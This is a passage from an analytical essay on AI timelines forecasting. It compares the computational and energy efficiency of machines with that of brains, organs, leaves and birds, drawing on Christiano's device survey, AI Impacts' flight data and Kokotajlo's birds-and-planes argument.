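The chip must also move its parameters from memory to the arithmetic units each time it uses them. Rubin can move 22 terabytes a second, so reading its full memory takes about 13 milliseconds, long enough to perform about 5e13 FLOP at 16 bits. Its memory holds 144 billion 16-bit parameters, and using each of them once for a single token takes only 3e11 FLOP, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

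Operators avoid this waste by batching, which means processing requests from many users together so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. Here it would take a batch of about 180 to keep the arithmetic units busy. Olin-Ammentorp describes the energy per token with a simple formula:

energy per token ≈ (m × b + k) / b

Here b is the number of requests in the batch, k is the fixed energy cost of loading the parameters, and m is the extra cost of each request. With one request, the user bears the whole of k. With a hundred, each bears a hundredth. This is one reason why the lone coding agent used so much more energy per token than the busy server. (It also had to keep rereading a growing record of its own work, and to wait while its tests ran.)

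The brain doesn't need to batch, because a synapse both stores a connection's strength and applies it, so the strength doesn't have to travel from a memory to a processor. It can therefore work efficiently on one person's problems without waiting for others to join. This difference matters less in a data centre with thousands of users than in a robot that has to react alone.

Brain activity is also sparse, because neurons fire rarely. A program that updated every synapse each millisecond would perform more than a thousand times as many operations as the brain to produce the same behaviour. Chips are best at dense arithmetic, which multiplies every input by every weight, including zeros, though some newer designs can skip the zeros. According to Chiel and colleagues, the energy use of dense hardware grows with the square of the number of neurons, while a brain's grows in proportion to that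 number.

A shortage of one resource can also increase the use of another. Carlsmith describes a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that would have needed 10,000 terabytes to store its synaptic strengths. Izhikevich did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. An estimate of the brain's needs based on the FLOP that program used would include much arithmetic that more memory would have made unnecessary.

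Chiel and colleagues doubt that anyone can state the brain's efficiency in FLOP until researchers define a biological equivalent, which some of them call the BioFlop. They warn that the brain's analog processes may make it hard to define. This is a reasonable objection to treating 1e15 as a measurement of what the brain does. It is a weaker objection to Carlsmith's budgets, which are only meant to be large enough to match the brain's performance.

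Most of these omissions affect the forecast through the price of useful computation more than through the amount a model needs. For example, a developer whose chips are idle half the time pays twice as much per FLOP. Sparse activity, however, should be counted in the multiplier, because a dense network may have to perform FLOP that a brain avoids.

### Architecture and the learning rule

FLOP per unit of experience and the number of units of experience both depend on the network's architecture and its learning rule, which comparisons with the brain often don't distinguish. The architecture determines how the network's units are connected and how often each parameter is used in a calculation. The learning rule is the procedure that changes the parameters in response to experience. Nearly all current systems use gradient descent, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect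 the error, then adjusts the parameters to reduce it.

Architecture determines the number of FLOP per parameter. A standard language model performs about two FLOP per parameter for each token. An image network that applies the same small filter at every position performs many more. A mixture-of-experts model performs fewer, because it sends each token through only a few of its parts. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that one such model, Mixtral-8×7B, used about as much energy per token as an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model, but its quality was closer to that of a 56-billion-parameter model. Mixtral's designers reduced the computation needed for a given performance without changing the learning rule.

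Architecture also affects how much data a learner needs. A network whose layout already suits its task has less to learn, and animals are born with a lot of such structure. A child who learns to recognise an animal from two pictures may have a better learning rule than a neural network, or an inherited visual system that makes the problem easy. The number of pictures alone is not enough to distinguish these explanations. To isolate the effect of the learning rule, a researcher would have to train the same architecture on the same data with two different rules, which nobody can do with a human brain.

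The brain's learning rule differs from standard training in some known ways. Olin-Ammentorp points out that standard training adjusts all of a model's parameters on all the available data, while the brain changes mainly the regions involved in a particular experience. He knows of no method that lets a large language model select its own updates as effectively. Chiel and colleagues add that people and animals often learn from a single event, while an artificial network weights a fact by how often it appears, regardless of its importance. These differences make it plausible that the brain's rule needs less data, but they do not show that it needs less computation, because a rule could save data by using more computation on each example.

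A trained network can be efficient even if its training was wasteful. Counting the FLOP it uses to label a picture measures the efficiency of its architecture and of the solution that training found, but not how much data or computation the training took. The table lists what each common kind of comparison measures.

| Comparison | Term it measures | Part of the multiplier? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and brains, in FLOP per joule | Joules per FLOP | No, it affects hardware prices |
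| Energy per word or task | Joules per FLOP × FLOP per task, after training | Only the FLOP |
| Artificial organs, solar panels, cameras and aircraft against natural counterparts | None directly; how well engineers' designs perform against evolution's | By analogy |
| Vision networks and the visual cortex | FLOP per unit of experience, after training | Yes |
| Bees and image classifiers | FLOP per unit of experience, at similar performance | Yes |
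| Game-playing systems and human players | Units of experience, and total training FLOP | Yes |
| Language models and a human lifetime | Units of experience, and total training FLOP | Yes |
| Theories of the brain's learning rule | Mainly units of experience, for a given architecture | Yes |

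## Artificial organs, solar panels and cameras compared with their natural counterparts

The idea that engineers' designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than natural ones draws on a short, informal survey that Paul Christiano wrote around 2018. He compared how much energy or mass engineered and evolved things need for a given level of performance at storing energy, collecting sunlight, moving joints and detecting light. If engineers fall short by a similar margin every time, that margin is a reasonable first guess for artificial brains too.

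| Device | Compared with biology | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | 3 OOM worse | Energy to run |
| Artificial heart | 1 to 2 OOM worse | Energy to run |
| Solar power | 1 OOM better | Share of sunlight converted |
| Solar power | 4 OOM worse | Payback time |
| Chemical energy storage | 2 OOM worse | Payback time |
| Camera sensor | 3 to 4 OOM worse | Overall performance for a given power |
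| Locomotion | 2 OOM worse | Energy to run |

Payback time is how long a device must run to collect or store as much energy as it took to make. Christiano's table also rates the V100 chip as 1 to 2 orders of magnitude worse than the brain on computation per watt and 4 orders of magnitude worse on the energy needed to make it.

These figures mix the energy a finished device uses to do its job with the energy needed to manufacture it. In Christiano's summary, human artifacts are typically 2 to 3 OOM less efficient to run than their natural counterparts, and the energy needed to manufacture them differs by a further 2 to 4 OOM. The gaps were smaller and more consistent than he had expected.

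Cotra gives ranges of 1 to 3 OOM for running costs and 3 to 5 OOM for manufacturing. Her range for running costs fits the table better than his. The six results that don't involve payback or manufacturing, including the chip, average about 1.75 OOM worse than nature when each range is counted at its midpoint. Her manufacturing range is lower than his if "a further 2 to 4" means on top of the running gap, for a total of 4 to 7 OOM. His separate calculations of manufacturing cost mostly come out near 6 OOM. The difference matters mainly for her adjustment to the lifetime hypothesis.

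### Dialysis machines and kidneys

A dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts for about 10 hours a week, or 6% of the time, which averages roughly 170 watts. Christiano had no measurement of the kidneys' energy use, so he guessed that they make up about 0.5% of the body's mass and use a similar share of its 80 watts, or about half a watt. The machine therefore uses about 340 times as much energy, a difference of 2.5 orders of magnitude, rounded to 3 in the table.

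Mass is a poor guide to how much energy an organ uses, though. By Christiano's figures, a heart weighs 0.3 kg, about the same as two kidneys, and uses 2.5 watts. If kidneys use as much energy per gram as the heart does, the gap falls to a factor of about 70, or less than two orders of magnitude.

He estimated manufacturing cost by dividing the $15,000 price of a dialysis machine among the 15 patients it can serve, which gives $1,000 per patient. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that would buy 20,000 kWh. The tissue of a 150-gram kidney contains about 0.2 kWh of energy, so the machine is 5 orders of magnitude worse. He lowered this to about 4 because the price includes licensing and other costs, and the dialysis industry has a reputation for inefficiency.

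The artificial heart compares better. He expected one to draw much less than 50 watts, which is less than 20 times what a natural heart uses.

### Solar panels and leaves

Solar panels convert a larger share of sunlight into usable energy than leaves do, but they take much longer to repay the energy that went into them. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. A plant that has doubled has collected enough energy to build another plant, so Christiano took the doubling time as its payback time. For solar power he started from a price of $1 per watt of capacity:

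$1 / ($0.05 per kWh) = 20 kWh per watt

20 kWh / 1 watt = 20,000 hours at full output

20,000 hours / 5 hours of peak sun a day = 4,000 days

That is 8,000 times as long as the plant takes, or about 4 OOM.

The calculation treats the full price of a solar farm as spending on energy, although much of it goes to labour, land and finance. For the plant, it counts only energy. Christiano knew that energy is usually a minority of the spending, and thought his method might make evolution look better by up to one order of magnitude.

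Direct estimates of the energy support that suspicion. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) puts the energy payback time of a solar power system at about one year. pv Europe, a trade publication, gives a range for rooftop systems from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 years in Canada.

| Source of the payback time | Days | Multiple of the plant's half day |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's price method | 4,000 | 8,000 (3.9 OOM) |
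| Rooftop system in Canada | 520 | 1,040 (3.0 OOM) |
| Typical system in 2026 | 365 | 730 (2.9 OOM) |
| Rooftop system in India | 160 | 320 (2.5 OOM) |

So the gap is closer to 3 OOM than 4, although part of the change comes from better panels since Christiano wrote. Unlike the energy figure, price includes the workers and factory needed to make a panel. A plant builds itself without either, so a fair comparison might count them. But prices also change for reasons unrelated to design. According to Philipps and Warmuth, the price of solar modules falls by about 26.7% each time cumulative production doubles. If the whole cost of a solar farm fell at that rate, seven or eight doublings would narrow the gap by an order of magnitude under Christiano's method, even if the panels took as much energy to make as before.

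His estimate of the energy needed to make solar panels and leaves is weaker still. He compared 10 square metres of panels, whose $2,000 price he converted to 40,000 kWh, with 40 grams of leaves containing 0.01 kWh, a gap of more than 6 orders of magnitude. He doubted the result himself, because it implied that a leaf captures the energy needed to make it in about a minute. One cause is that his figure for the weight of the leaves is too low. Elsewhere he gives rice leaves as 20 to 50 grams per square metre, so 10 square metres would weigh 200 to 500 grams. The gap falls below 5 orders of magnitude if we correct the weight and assume that panels generate the energy needed to make them in one year, instead of estimating that energy from their price.

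### Results with less behind them

Christiano compared energy storage in the liver, which turns sugar into fat, with industrial plants that turn electricity into gas and then liquefy it. The plants would have to run for about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as they took to make, and the liver for about 12. The gap is more than 3 orders of magnitude, but the table lists 2. Christiano thought the comparison was unfair to engineers because electricity is already more useful than sugar, and he may have adjusted for that. The 12-hour figure also depends on his guess that a fifth of the liver does this work.

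The most balanced camera sensor he found, made by Atmel in 2003, used about 10 times as much power as the eye, with 10 times lower resolution in time and 100 times lower precision. Multiplying these gives a 4 OOM advantage for the eye. He thought that was too generous to the eye, because the published tests had measured it at its best on each quality separately. For example, the eye is sharpest only at the centre of the visual field, and researchers use coarse patterns to test how fast a flicker it can detect. He settled on about 3 OOM.

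Christiano shows no calculation for locomotion. His notes list some facts he wanted to look into, such as a 20 kg robot arm that lifts 5 kg while a 4 kg human arm lifts 20 kg, but none of them gives the energy used in moving. Other researchers have found that actuators, the parts that produce motion, are better than muscle in some respects. In *Characterization and Thermal Management of a DC Motor-Driven Resonant Actuator* (2020), a study of small robots with moving limbs or wings, the actuators delivered on average 340% more power for their weight than biological ones. *Breaking speed scaling in quadrupedal robots via Huygens' coupled-pendulum dynamics* (2026) also states that modern actuators have more power for their weight and higher peak torque than muscle. But four-legged robots run much more slowly than animals, partly because small errors in balance and step timing build up.

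Neither study measured energy use, so Christiano's 2 OOM could still be right. But engineers can evidently build a worse machine than nature's even when they have a better component. Similarly, a computer chip that matches the brain on FLOP per joule might still run a wasteful algorithm.

The average gap across all organs is probably larger than the gap for the organs Christiano compared, because those are the ones engineers came fairly close to matching. He left out the liver's other functions, the intestines and the reproductive system because engineers have no comparable substitute or because nobody can say exactly what a substitute should do. He pointed out that an artificial organ 100 times less efficient than the natural one would often be useless to a patient, so nobody invests in building it.

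Other omissions favour biology. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, lists 32 candidate problems in *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions*, its plan for a more systematic study. Machines far outdo any animal at some of them, such as travelling quickly, building tall structures and recording sound. AI Impacts had no results when it published the plan. Christiano himself wanted a more representative sample, though he admitted it was hard to say what that would mean.

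### How far behind the first devices were

Cotra's forecast concerns the first transformative model, so the first useful version of each device may be a better guide than today's. AI Impacts planned to ask how efficient engineers' designs were when they first matched evolution's performance. Christiano made some rough historical notes on a related question, when each device became practical and how good it was then:

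- Dialysis became reasonably economical in the 1960s. Artificial hearts and lungs came later, perhaps only very recently.
- Solar panels became practical in the 1960s, when they cost about 100 times as much as when he wrote and may have been ten times heavier for the same power. By his price method, their payback time was then about 6 OOM worse than a plant's.
- Companies began selling digital cameras seriously in the 1980s. A one-megapixel camera cost $10,000 in 1991, about 4 OOM worse than a modern one in performance for the price. Its raw performance was 1 to 2 OOM lower, which put it 4 or 5 OOM behind the eye.

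People therefore bought solar panels and digital cameras when they were much further behind their natural counterparts than they are now. If AI follows the same pattern, the first transformative model could be considerably less efficient than a 2 OOM penalty implies.

However, these devices became useful without matching their natural counterparts. Photographers had a reason to buy even a poor camera because it could keep a picture, which an eye cannot do. The history therefore also supports Cotra's tenfold reduction for an easier job.

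### Whether evolution reaches the best possible design

How much a machine could improve on the brain depends partly on how close evolution comes to the best possible design. Noosphere89 (2022) asked this question on the online forum LessWrong in *Does biology reliably find the global maximum, or at least get close?* Jacob Cannell answered that evolution reliably finds Pareto-optimal designs, which can't get better in one respect without getting worse in another. His examples were the eye, the brain and the machinery of the cell, which he argued copies and reads genetic information using close to the minimum energy physics allows. In his view, anyone who thinks they have found a flaw in an evolved design is probably wrong.

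Steven Byrnes offered photosynthesis as a counterexample. The best artificial system he knew of combined a solar cell that converts 39% of sunlight into electricity with electrolysis, which uses the electricity to make fuel at up to 95% efficiency. Together they would store 37% of the sunlight as chemical energy. The best plants store about 4.3%, so the artificial system would be almost nine times as efficient.

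Cannell replied that the answer depends on which stage of photosynthesis one measures:

| Product of photosynthesis | Share of sunlight stored | Advantage of the engineered system |
|---|---|---|
| ATP and NADPH, the molecules that power the cell | 28% | 1.3 times |
| Sugar | 9.2% | 4 times |
| Harvestable plant matter | 3 to 6% | 6 to 12 times |

Byrnes preferred the lowest figures. Plants in full sun have to get rid of up to 80% of the light energy they absorb to avoid damage, while most solar cells work well in direct sunlight. Cannell also cited an experiment in which a culture of algae reached 47% efficiency, counting only the light that algae can use. The same researchers estimated that algae could in practice store at most 18% of all sunlight, about half of what Byrnes's system would.

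The result also depends on the solar panel. Philipps and Warmuth report efficiencies of just under 25% for commercial silicon modules and 47.6% for the best laboratory cells under concentrated light. With the same electrolysis, the commercial module would store about 24% of the sunlight's energy, less than a plant captures in ATP and NADPH. The laboratory cell would store about 45%.

Another participant, a biomedical engineering student called DirectedEvolution, doubted that the comparison meant much, since a plant can't grow on electricity and a power grid can't run on ATP. This is a good objection to expressing the gap as a single number. It also shows why Cannell's claim is hard to test. A solar panel cannot grow, repair itself or make seeds, so it is not better than a leaf in every respect, however much sunlight it converts.

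For the same reason, a forecaster could infer little about the efficiency multiplier even if the brain were Pareto-optimal, meaning that nobody could improve it without giving something up. An AI developer can give up qualities that only an animal needs, such as growing from a single cell, and might get a system that thinks as well with less computation.

There are also reasons to doubt that evolution always gets so close. One participant in the LessWrong discussion mentioned a biotech company that had made poplar trees grow faster by adding genes from pumpkins and green algae. This is better evidence than solar panels because the improvement uses biological materials, though faster growth may harm the trees in some other way. *The computational complexity of progress* describes Kaznatcheev's comparison of evolution to finding a way through a maze. Even when there is a single best design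 and every small improvement leads toward it, the route can become extremely long as the number of traits grows. *On Neuromechanical Approaches for the Study of Biological Grasp and Manipulation* (2017) concludes that animals probably control their movements with strategies that are good enough rather than optimal, because they face many changing demands at once.

### From organs to learning algorithms

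The argument for applying the survey to AI is that natural selection produced the brain, as it did the kidney and the eye, and had hundreds of millions of years to improve it. The brain uses about a quarter of the 80 watts that Christiano assumed for the whole body, so a wasteful brain would have put an animal at a serious disadvantage. If artificial devices for unrelated jobs are all 1 to 3 OOM worse than their natural counterparts, an artificial brain will probably fall somewhere near that range.

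The strength of this inference depends on how closely the results agree, as AI Impacts noted in its plan, and they agree only loosely. Solar power alone ranges from 1 OOM better to 4 OOM worse depending on the measure, a wider spread than between any two devices on running cost.

A more basic problem is that Christiano compared energy, mass and money, while the efficiency multiplier compares amounts of computation. Much of biology's advantage comes from physical construction. Animal tissue takes about 1 kWh per kilogram to make, and industrial materials take between 1 and 20 kWh, so raw materials account for little more than 1 OOM of the manufacturing gap. Christiano attributed biology's lead to the way bodies assemble complex structures, which they do very efficiently at the scale of a cell and above. A learning algorithm has no physical structure to assemble, and Cotra's forecast already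 includes the cost of making the chips that run it in the price of computation. Penalising the algorithm for that cost too would count it twice.

Cotra's analogy between manufacturing an organ and training a mind has a similar weakness. Christiano estimated that making a brain's tissue takes about 2 kWh. Running the brain at 20 watts for 32 years takes about 5,600 kWh, nearly 3,000 times as much. Biology's advantage in manufacturing comes from using little energy to make tissue. Since making tissue accounts for a tiny part of the energy that goes into an educated adult brain, this advantage gives little reason to expect that brains also learn efficiently.

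Engineers were also under less pressure to save energy than evolving animals were. Dialysis uses an average of 170 watts per patient, which costs about $75 a year at Christiano's electricity price, so a manufacturer would gain little by reducing it. An animal that wasted energy could starve. AI developers' incentives are closer to the animal's, because they spend heavily on computation and can train a better model if they waste less of it. This suggests that machine learning could trail the brain in computational efficiency by less than medical devices trail natural organs in energy efficiency.

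Astral Codex Ten illustrates a broader objection with a Victorian scientist who tries to predict when people will build spaceships. The only large object he knows that travels through space is the moon, so he works out when ships will be as big as the moon. The objection seems too harsh on forecasts that start from the brain's computation, since computation clearly has something to do with thinking. It applies better to the survey of organs, because nobody has shown that a kidney's power use is related to how much computation a learner needs.

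In 2020, the survey was a sensible source for a first guess, because nobody had built a machine that could do everything a brain does. But the survey can't show whether the penalty should be 10 or 1,000. A comparison of a machine and an animal on the same task, with both measured in FLOP, deserves more weight than any of the device comparisons in Christiano's table.

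## Flight as a measured case of machines catching up with animals

Christiano's survey mostly compared modern devices with organs, so it shows little about how quickly engineers catch up with nature. For flight, there are comparable figures for machines from 1903 onwards. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares nine machines with two animals, the wandering albatross and the monarch butterfly. Its main measure is how much mass a flyer moves, and how far, for each joule of energy:

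score = mass × speed / energy used per second

A flyer that scores 1 kg·m/J can move one kilogram one metre on one joule.

The researchers chose their cases informally. They started with the two animals and the Boeing 747, found the scores surprisingly close, and then looked for machines built to save fuel. These included a paramotor (a paraglider with a propeller strapped to the pilot's back), the pedal-powered Gossamer Albatross, which crossed the English Channel, and the Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane that crossed the Atlantic on a gallon of fuel. The years below are for first flights or record crossings.

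| Flyer | Year | Score, kg·m/J | Midpoint | Albatross's lead | Distance, m/kJ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | – | 1.4–3.0 | 2.2 | – | 240 |
| Monarch butterfly | – | 0.065–0.36 | 0.21 | 10 times | 100,000–600,000 |
| Wright Flyer | 1903 | 0.022–0.061 | 0.042 | 52 times | 0.08–0.18 |
| Wright Model B | 1910 | 0.036–0.12 | 0.078 | 28 times | 0.10–0.21 |
| Vickers Vimy | 1917 | 0.081–0.25 | 0.17 | 13 times | 0.025–0.05 |
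| P-51 Mustang | 1940 | 0.25–0.50 | 0.38 | 6 times | 0.073–0.092 |
| Gossamer Albatross | 1979 | 0.19–0.46 | 0.32 | 7 times | 2–4.6 |
| Airbus A320 | 1987 | 0.33–0.61 | 0.47 | 5 times | 0.0078 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 1988 | 0.39–0.83 | 0.61 | 4 times | 0.0021 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm | 2003 | 0.086–0.16 | 0.12 | 18 times | 32 |
| Paramotor | – | 0.058–0.10 | 0.079 | 28 times | 0.36 |

### How far behind the Wright Flyer was

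AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Wright Flyer* (2020) estimates the plane's energy use in two ways. The engine delivered 6 to 12 kilowatts and turned about 24.5% of the fuel's energy into motion, so it burned fuel at a rate of 25 to 49 kilowatts. A 1904 newspaper report that the plane used almost ten pounds of petrol an hour implies 55 kilowatts. The plane weighed 274 kg empty and 338 kg fully loaded, and its longest early flight covered 852 feet in 59 seconds, an average of 4.4 metres per second.

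In *Energy efficiency of wandering albatross flight*, Fernandez (2020) used an average ground speed of 12 metres per second and a metabolic study that implies the bird uses about 50 watts in flight. Adult albatrosses of this species weigh 5.9 to 12.7 kg.

Flyer, worst case: 274 kg × 4.4 m/s / 55,000 W = 0.022 kg·m/J

Albatross, worst case: 5.9 kg × 12 m/s / 50 W = 1.4 kg·m/J

At the midpoints of their efficiency ranges, the albatross was about 50 times as efficient as the first successful plane, a difference of 1.7 orders of magnitude. At the extremes of the ranges, the ratio could be as low as 23 or as high as about 140. The butterfly was only about five times as efficient as the plane.

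Wind accounts for much of the gap with the albatross. The Flyer's 4.4 metres per second is its speed over the ground, into a strong headwind. In a telegram home that day, Orville Wright reported a wind of 21 miles an hour and an average airspeed of 31 miles an hour, or 13.9 metres per second. At that airspeed, the Flyer would score 0.07 to 0.19, and the albatross's lead would shrink to a factor of about 17.

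The albatross, meanwhile, gets free energy from the wind by soaring, and AI Impacts did not count that energy. A rough calculation shows how much it matters. In steady level flight, the score depends on only two properties of the flyer:

score = (share of fuel energy turned into thrust) × (lift-to-drag ratio) / 9.8

Muscle turns roughly a quarter of its fuel into work, and an albatross has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20, so in still air it would score around 0.5. That is about four times the Flyer's score through the air and slightly below the 747's.

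The butterfly also depends on soaring. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of monarch butterfly flight* (2020) assumes that it soars 50% to 85% of the time. The paper's figures for powered flight alone work out at 0.06 to 0.09 kg·m/J, no better than the Flyer. These numbers are very rough, partly because AI Impacts could not find a figure for a monarch's energy use in flight and used one for another butterfly.

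Whether to count the wind depends on the purpose of the comparison. A comparison of wings and engines should leave it out. But soaring is a skill that lets a bird do the same job with less energy, and a brain may have similar tricks for saving computation. The published gap of about 50 is therefore a reasonable upper figure for the first plane, and the gap in still air is about 4.

### How long the gap took to close

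By AI Impacts' figures, planes had nearly caught up with the soaring butterfly by 1917 and had overtaken it by 1940. They never caught up with the soaring albatross. Eighty-five years after the first flight, the albatross was still between 1.7 and 7.7 times as efficient as the 747.

However, the early progress in the table is probably not real. The Wright Model B's score uses its cruising speed through the air, so it should be compared with the Flyer's corrected score, which is higher. The Vimy's score also looks too high, because AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Vickers Vimy plane* (2020) lists 360 horsepower, but the plane had two engines of that power. Counting both engines halves the score to between 0.04 and 0.12, about the same as the Model B's.

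With these corrections, efficiency did not improve in the first 14 years, when builders had more urgent problems than fuel use. It then rose more than fourfold by 1940, and by only another 60% in the next half century. This history is rough, since AI Impacts did not look for the most efficient plane of each period, and bombers and fighters are designed for different jobs. But it does not support the assumption that designers quickly remove the inefficiency of a first successful design.

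The later slowdown is easier to explain. No engine can turn more than 100% of its fuel's energy into thrust, and lift-to-drag ratios are hard to raise in a plane that also has to carry passengers. AI Impacts noticed that all 11 scores fell within two orders of magnitude and suspected that something natural kept them in that range. It's less clear that learning algorithms face such a close limit.

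### Other measures change the ranking

AI Impacts also measured distance flown per unit of energy, without adjusting for mass. A monarch butterfly can fly at least 100 km on a kilojoule, the energy in about a quarter of a raspberry. The best machine, the Spirit of Butts' Farm, flies 32 metres on the same energy, so the butterfly goes 3,000 to 20,000 times as far. A 747 flies about two millimetres. By this measure, planes have become worse since 1903, when the Wright Flyer flew about 60 times as far per kilojoule as a 747 does.

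The measure mostly favors small fliers, and a monarch butterfly weighs 0.6 grams. AI Impacts wanted to include tiny drones but found no data. The machine closest in size to an albatross is the Spirit of Butts' Farm, which weighs roughly 3 to 5 kg and scores 18 times lower than the bird on the main measure. A century after the Wrights, engineers were further behind the albatross with a machine near its size than the 747 comparison suggests, at least if the bird's use of wind is counted.

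Within seven years of the first flight, aeroplanes were faster than the albatross. *Energy efficiency of Wright model B* (Fernandez, 2020) lists a cruising speed of 17.9 metres per second for the Model B, 50% faster than the albatross's average. A 747 cruises at about 250 metres per second.

Machines compare even better on payload, since neither animal carries much besides itself. Counting only the 204 kg of people and fuel it could lift, the Model B scores about 0.03 kg·m/J. AI Impacts' figures for the 747 imply a mass between about 186 and 395 tonnes. If those are its empty and full weights, it scores about 0.44 for its load, some 14 times better than the Model B, compared with 8 times better for total mass. People paid for planes because of their speed and payload, so aviation changed the world even though the albatross remained more efficient.

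### Kokotajlo's argument from birds and planes

AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo used this history to challenge a common reason for expecting transformative AI to be far away. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, he argues that the brain's complexity, mystery and efficiency are almost no evidence that AI will be hard to build. Evolution produces complex, efficient designs even where a simple, wasteful one would suit an engineer well.

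He asks the reader to suppose that transformative AI needs only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Human brains would look the same in that world as they do in ours. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy, slow its owner down and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give a child more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution would therefore still have favoured compact brains with built-in instincts, and it could search for clever designs with little extra testing because it was already testing millions of animals. Some of the brain's complexity may exist to make people want things that help them reproduce, rather than to make them intelligent.

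If the brain would look the same whether AI is easy or hard, we cannot judge from its appearance which is true. This is a strong argument against inferring difficulty from efficiency alone, but it does not show that the efficiency multiplier is small. Kokotajlo's imagined network would need 100 times the computation of a human lifetime, or 1e26 FLOP on Cotra's central estimate for the brain.

Kokotajlo also argues that a forecaster could have dated the invention of flight from one measure, the power-to-weight ratio of engines. His research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, plotted the ratios of historical engines against that of bird muscle. Powered flight arrived at about the time engines matched the muscle. Kokotajlo concludes that engine progress determined the decade in which the aeroplane was invented, though insight and experiment determined who invented it.

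The data are patchy. Many of the steam engine figures divide power by the weight of a whole locomotive, and the figure for muscle comes from one species of bird. Kokotajlo thinks correcting these problems would not change the overall picture, and errors of a factor of two would matter little on a graph covering such a long period of improvement.

Kokotajlo suggests that the key variables for AI are network size and training time. The equivalent of matching bird muscle would be training a network as large as a human brain for as long as a human lifetime. Cotra's lifetime hypothesis starts from the same point, before she adjusts it by a factor of 1,000. If AI follows the same pattern as flight, transformative AI should arrive within a few years of that milestone. Kokotajlo calls the precedent weak evidence for this, and he deliberately leaves the exact definitions of size and training time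 open.

That makes the prediction hard to check. Google's PaLM passed the lifetime total in 2022 without transforming the economy, but it had far fewer parameters than a brain has synapses, so it reached the milestone in total computation but not in size.

### Replies to the argument

The most serious doubt about the analogy is whether any variable limits intelligence the way engine power limits flight. A plane that cannot produce enough thrust for its weight will not take off, and engineers can calculate roughly how much it needs. Nobody has a comparable equation for how much computation intelligence requires. Flight also evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, while human-level intelligence evolved once, which suggests that flight may be an easier problem.

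Kokotajlo answers that having more of the key variable makes the design problem easier. He argues that with engines 100 times more powerful for their weight, people could have flown in very crude machines. He described one with rotors on a U-shaped frame and a low centre of gravity meant to keep it stable. A reader pointed out that a low centre of gravity would not stabilise it. Kokotajlo conceded the mistake, and later wrote that it had made him take more seriously the possibility that AI researchers are missing important insights. He still has good reason to expect computation to help, because researchers can use it to train larger networks and to test more designs.

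Even in flight, the engine power needed depended on the design. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscle produces about ten times less power for its weight than bird muscle, yet a person pedalled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. Better materials and a very light frame made up for an engine well below his threshold, but not until 76 years after the Wrights' first flight. His threshold therefore holds for the designs of 1903, and the equivalent threshold for AI would also fall as algorithms improve.

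Flight is also a single case, and Kokotajlo knew when it was invented before he looked at the engines. He guessed that power-to-weight was the key variable before he saw the data, which makes his case somewhat stronger. But a forecaster in 1890 would have had to choose that variable over wing shape, steering or fuel use without hindsight. Other technologies may not fit the pattern. Readers suggested nuclear fusion, where reactors have reached the temperature of the sun's core without producing commercial power. That example is weakened by the fact that a small piece of the sun gives off very little power, so a useful reactor needs more extreme conditions than those in the sun's core. Kokotajlo wanted a systematic study of attempts to build things that nature already had.

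The objection most relevant to Cotra's forecast concerns data, and Kokotajlo raised it himself. The objection goes that transformative AI would have to do jobs such as running companies or designing chips, where experience is scarce and mistakes are expensive, so it may need to learn from as little data as a person does. Researchers had tried for decades to achieve this, and larger networks improved too slowly to get there with a few more orders of magnitude of computation. Kokotajlo was not convinced, because he thought someone in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes would need a bird's energy efficiency or its control in the air, and would have been wrong on both counts.

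Energy efficiency is a poor parallel for data efficiency, though. The Wrights' 59-second flight burned less than 75 grams of petrol, so a 50-fold disadvantage meant burning very little extra fuel. A network that needs 50 times as much data as a more efficient learner also needs about 50 times as much computation to train, and training is the main expense in Cotra's forecast. An inefficient AI might still work, as the inefficient plane did, but its developer would have to wait until the computation became affordable.

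### What flight implies for the multiplier

The Wright Flyer is a better guide to the first transformative model than the 747 is. It used between 4 and 50 times as much energy as an albatross for the same work, depending on whether wind is counted. Mature airliners use from slightly less than the albatross to about 4 times as much. Cotra's central factor of 10 falls within the Wright Flyer's range. The penalty of 100 that she assumed for equal performance is above that range, but still within the uncertainty of the published figures. A forecaster who took the multiplier from mature aircraft would set it too low.

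The minute-long flight at Kitty Hawk did not transform anything, however. The Vimy, which made the first non-stop Atlantic crossing, is closer to a machine with economic and military importance. If both of the Vimy's engines are counted, the albatross was about 27 times as efficient, or about 6 times in still air. So the range hardly changes if "first success" means the first useful plane.

Kokotajlo's data give a lower multiplier for the Flyer, about 1, because its engine roughly matched bird muscle in power for its weight. The choice between 1 and the range of 4 to 50 depends on whether computation is more like engine power or fuel. If a network starts to work once it is big enough, engine power is the better comparison. But Cotra's multiplier assumes equal performance, so it is closer to comparing the fuel a plane and a bird use for the same journey.

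## Image recognition networks compared with the visual cortex

For vision, unlike flight, researchers can count the FLOP a machine uses and compare the machine with the part of the brain that does similar work. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. A researcher picks a brain region whose job an artificial system can already do, estimates how much computation the system uses, and divides by the region's share of the brain. If a network needs 1e12 FLOP/s to do the work of 1% of the brain, the whole brain's work should take about 1e14 FLOP/s.

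Unlike Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate, this method needs no theory of what a neuron or synapse computes, but it requires knowing what the region does and whether the network does the same thing. Carlsmith doubted that we know either and gave the results less weight.

### From one picture to the whole brain

The visual cortex processes signals from the eyes. They arrive first in an area called V1, then pass through areas that respond to more complex features. Image classifiers are an obvious choice to compare with it because they reached human accuracy early. On the standard ImageNet test, a person or network gets five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belongs to. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that five untrained people scored between 74% and 89%. A network called AlexNet passed their median of 81% in 2012. The highest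 score on record for a person who had studied the categories is 94.9%, and a network scored 95.5% in 2015.

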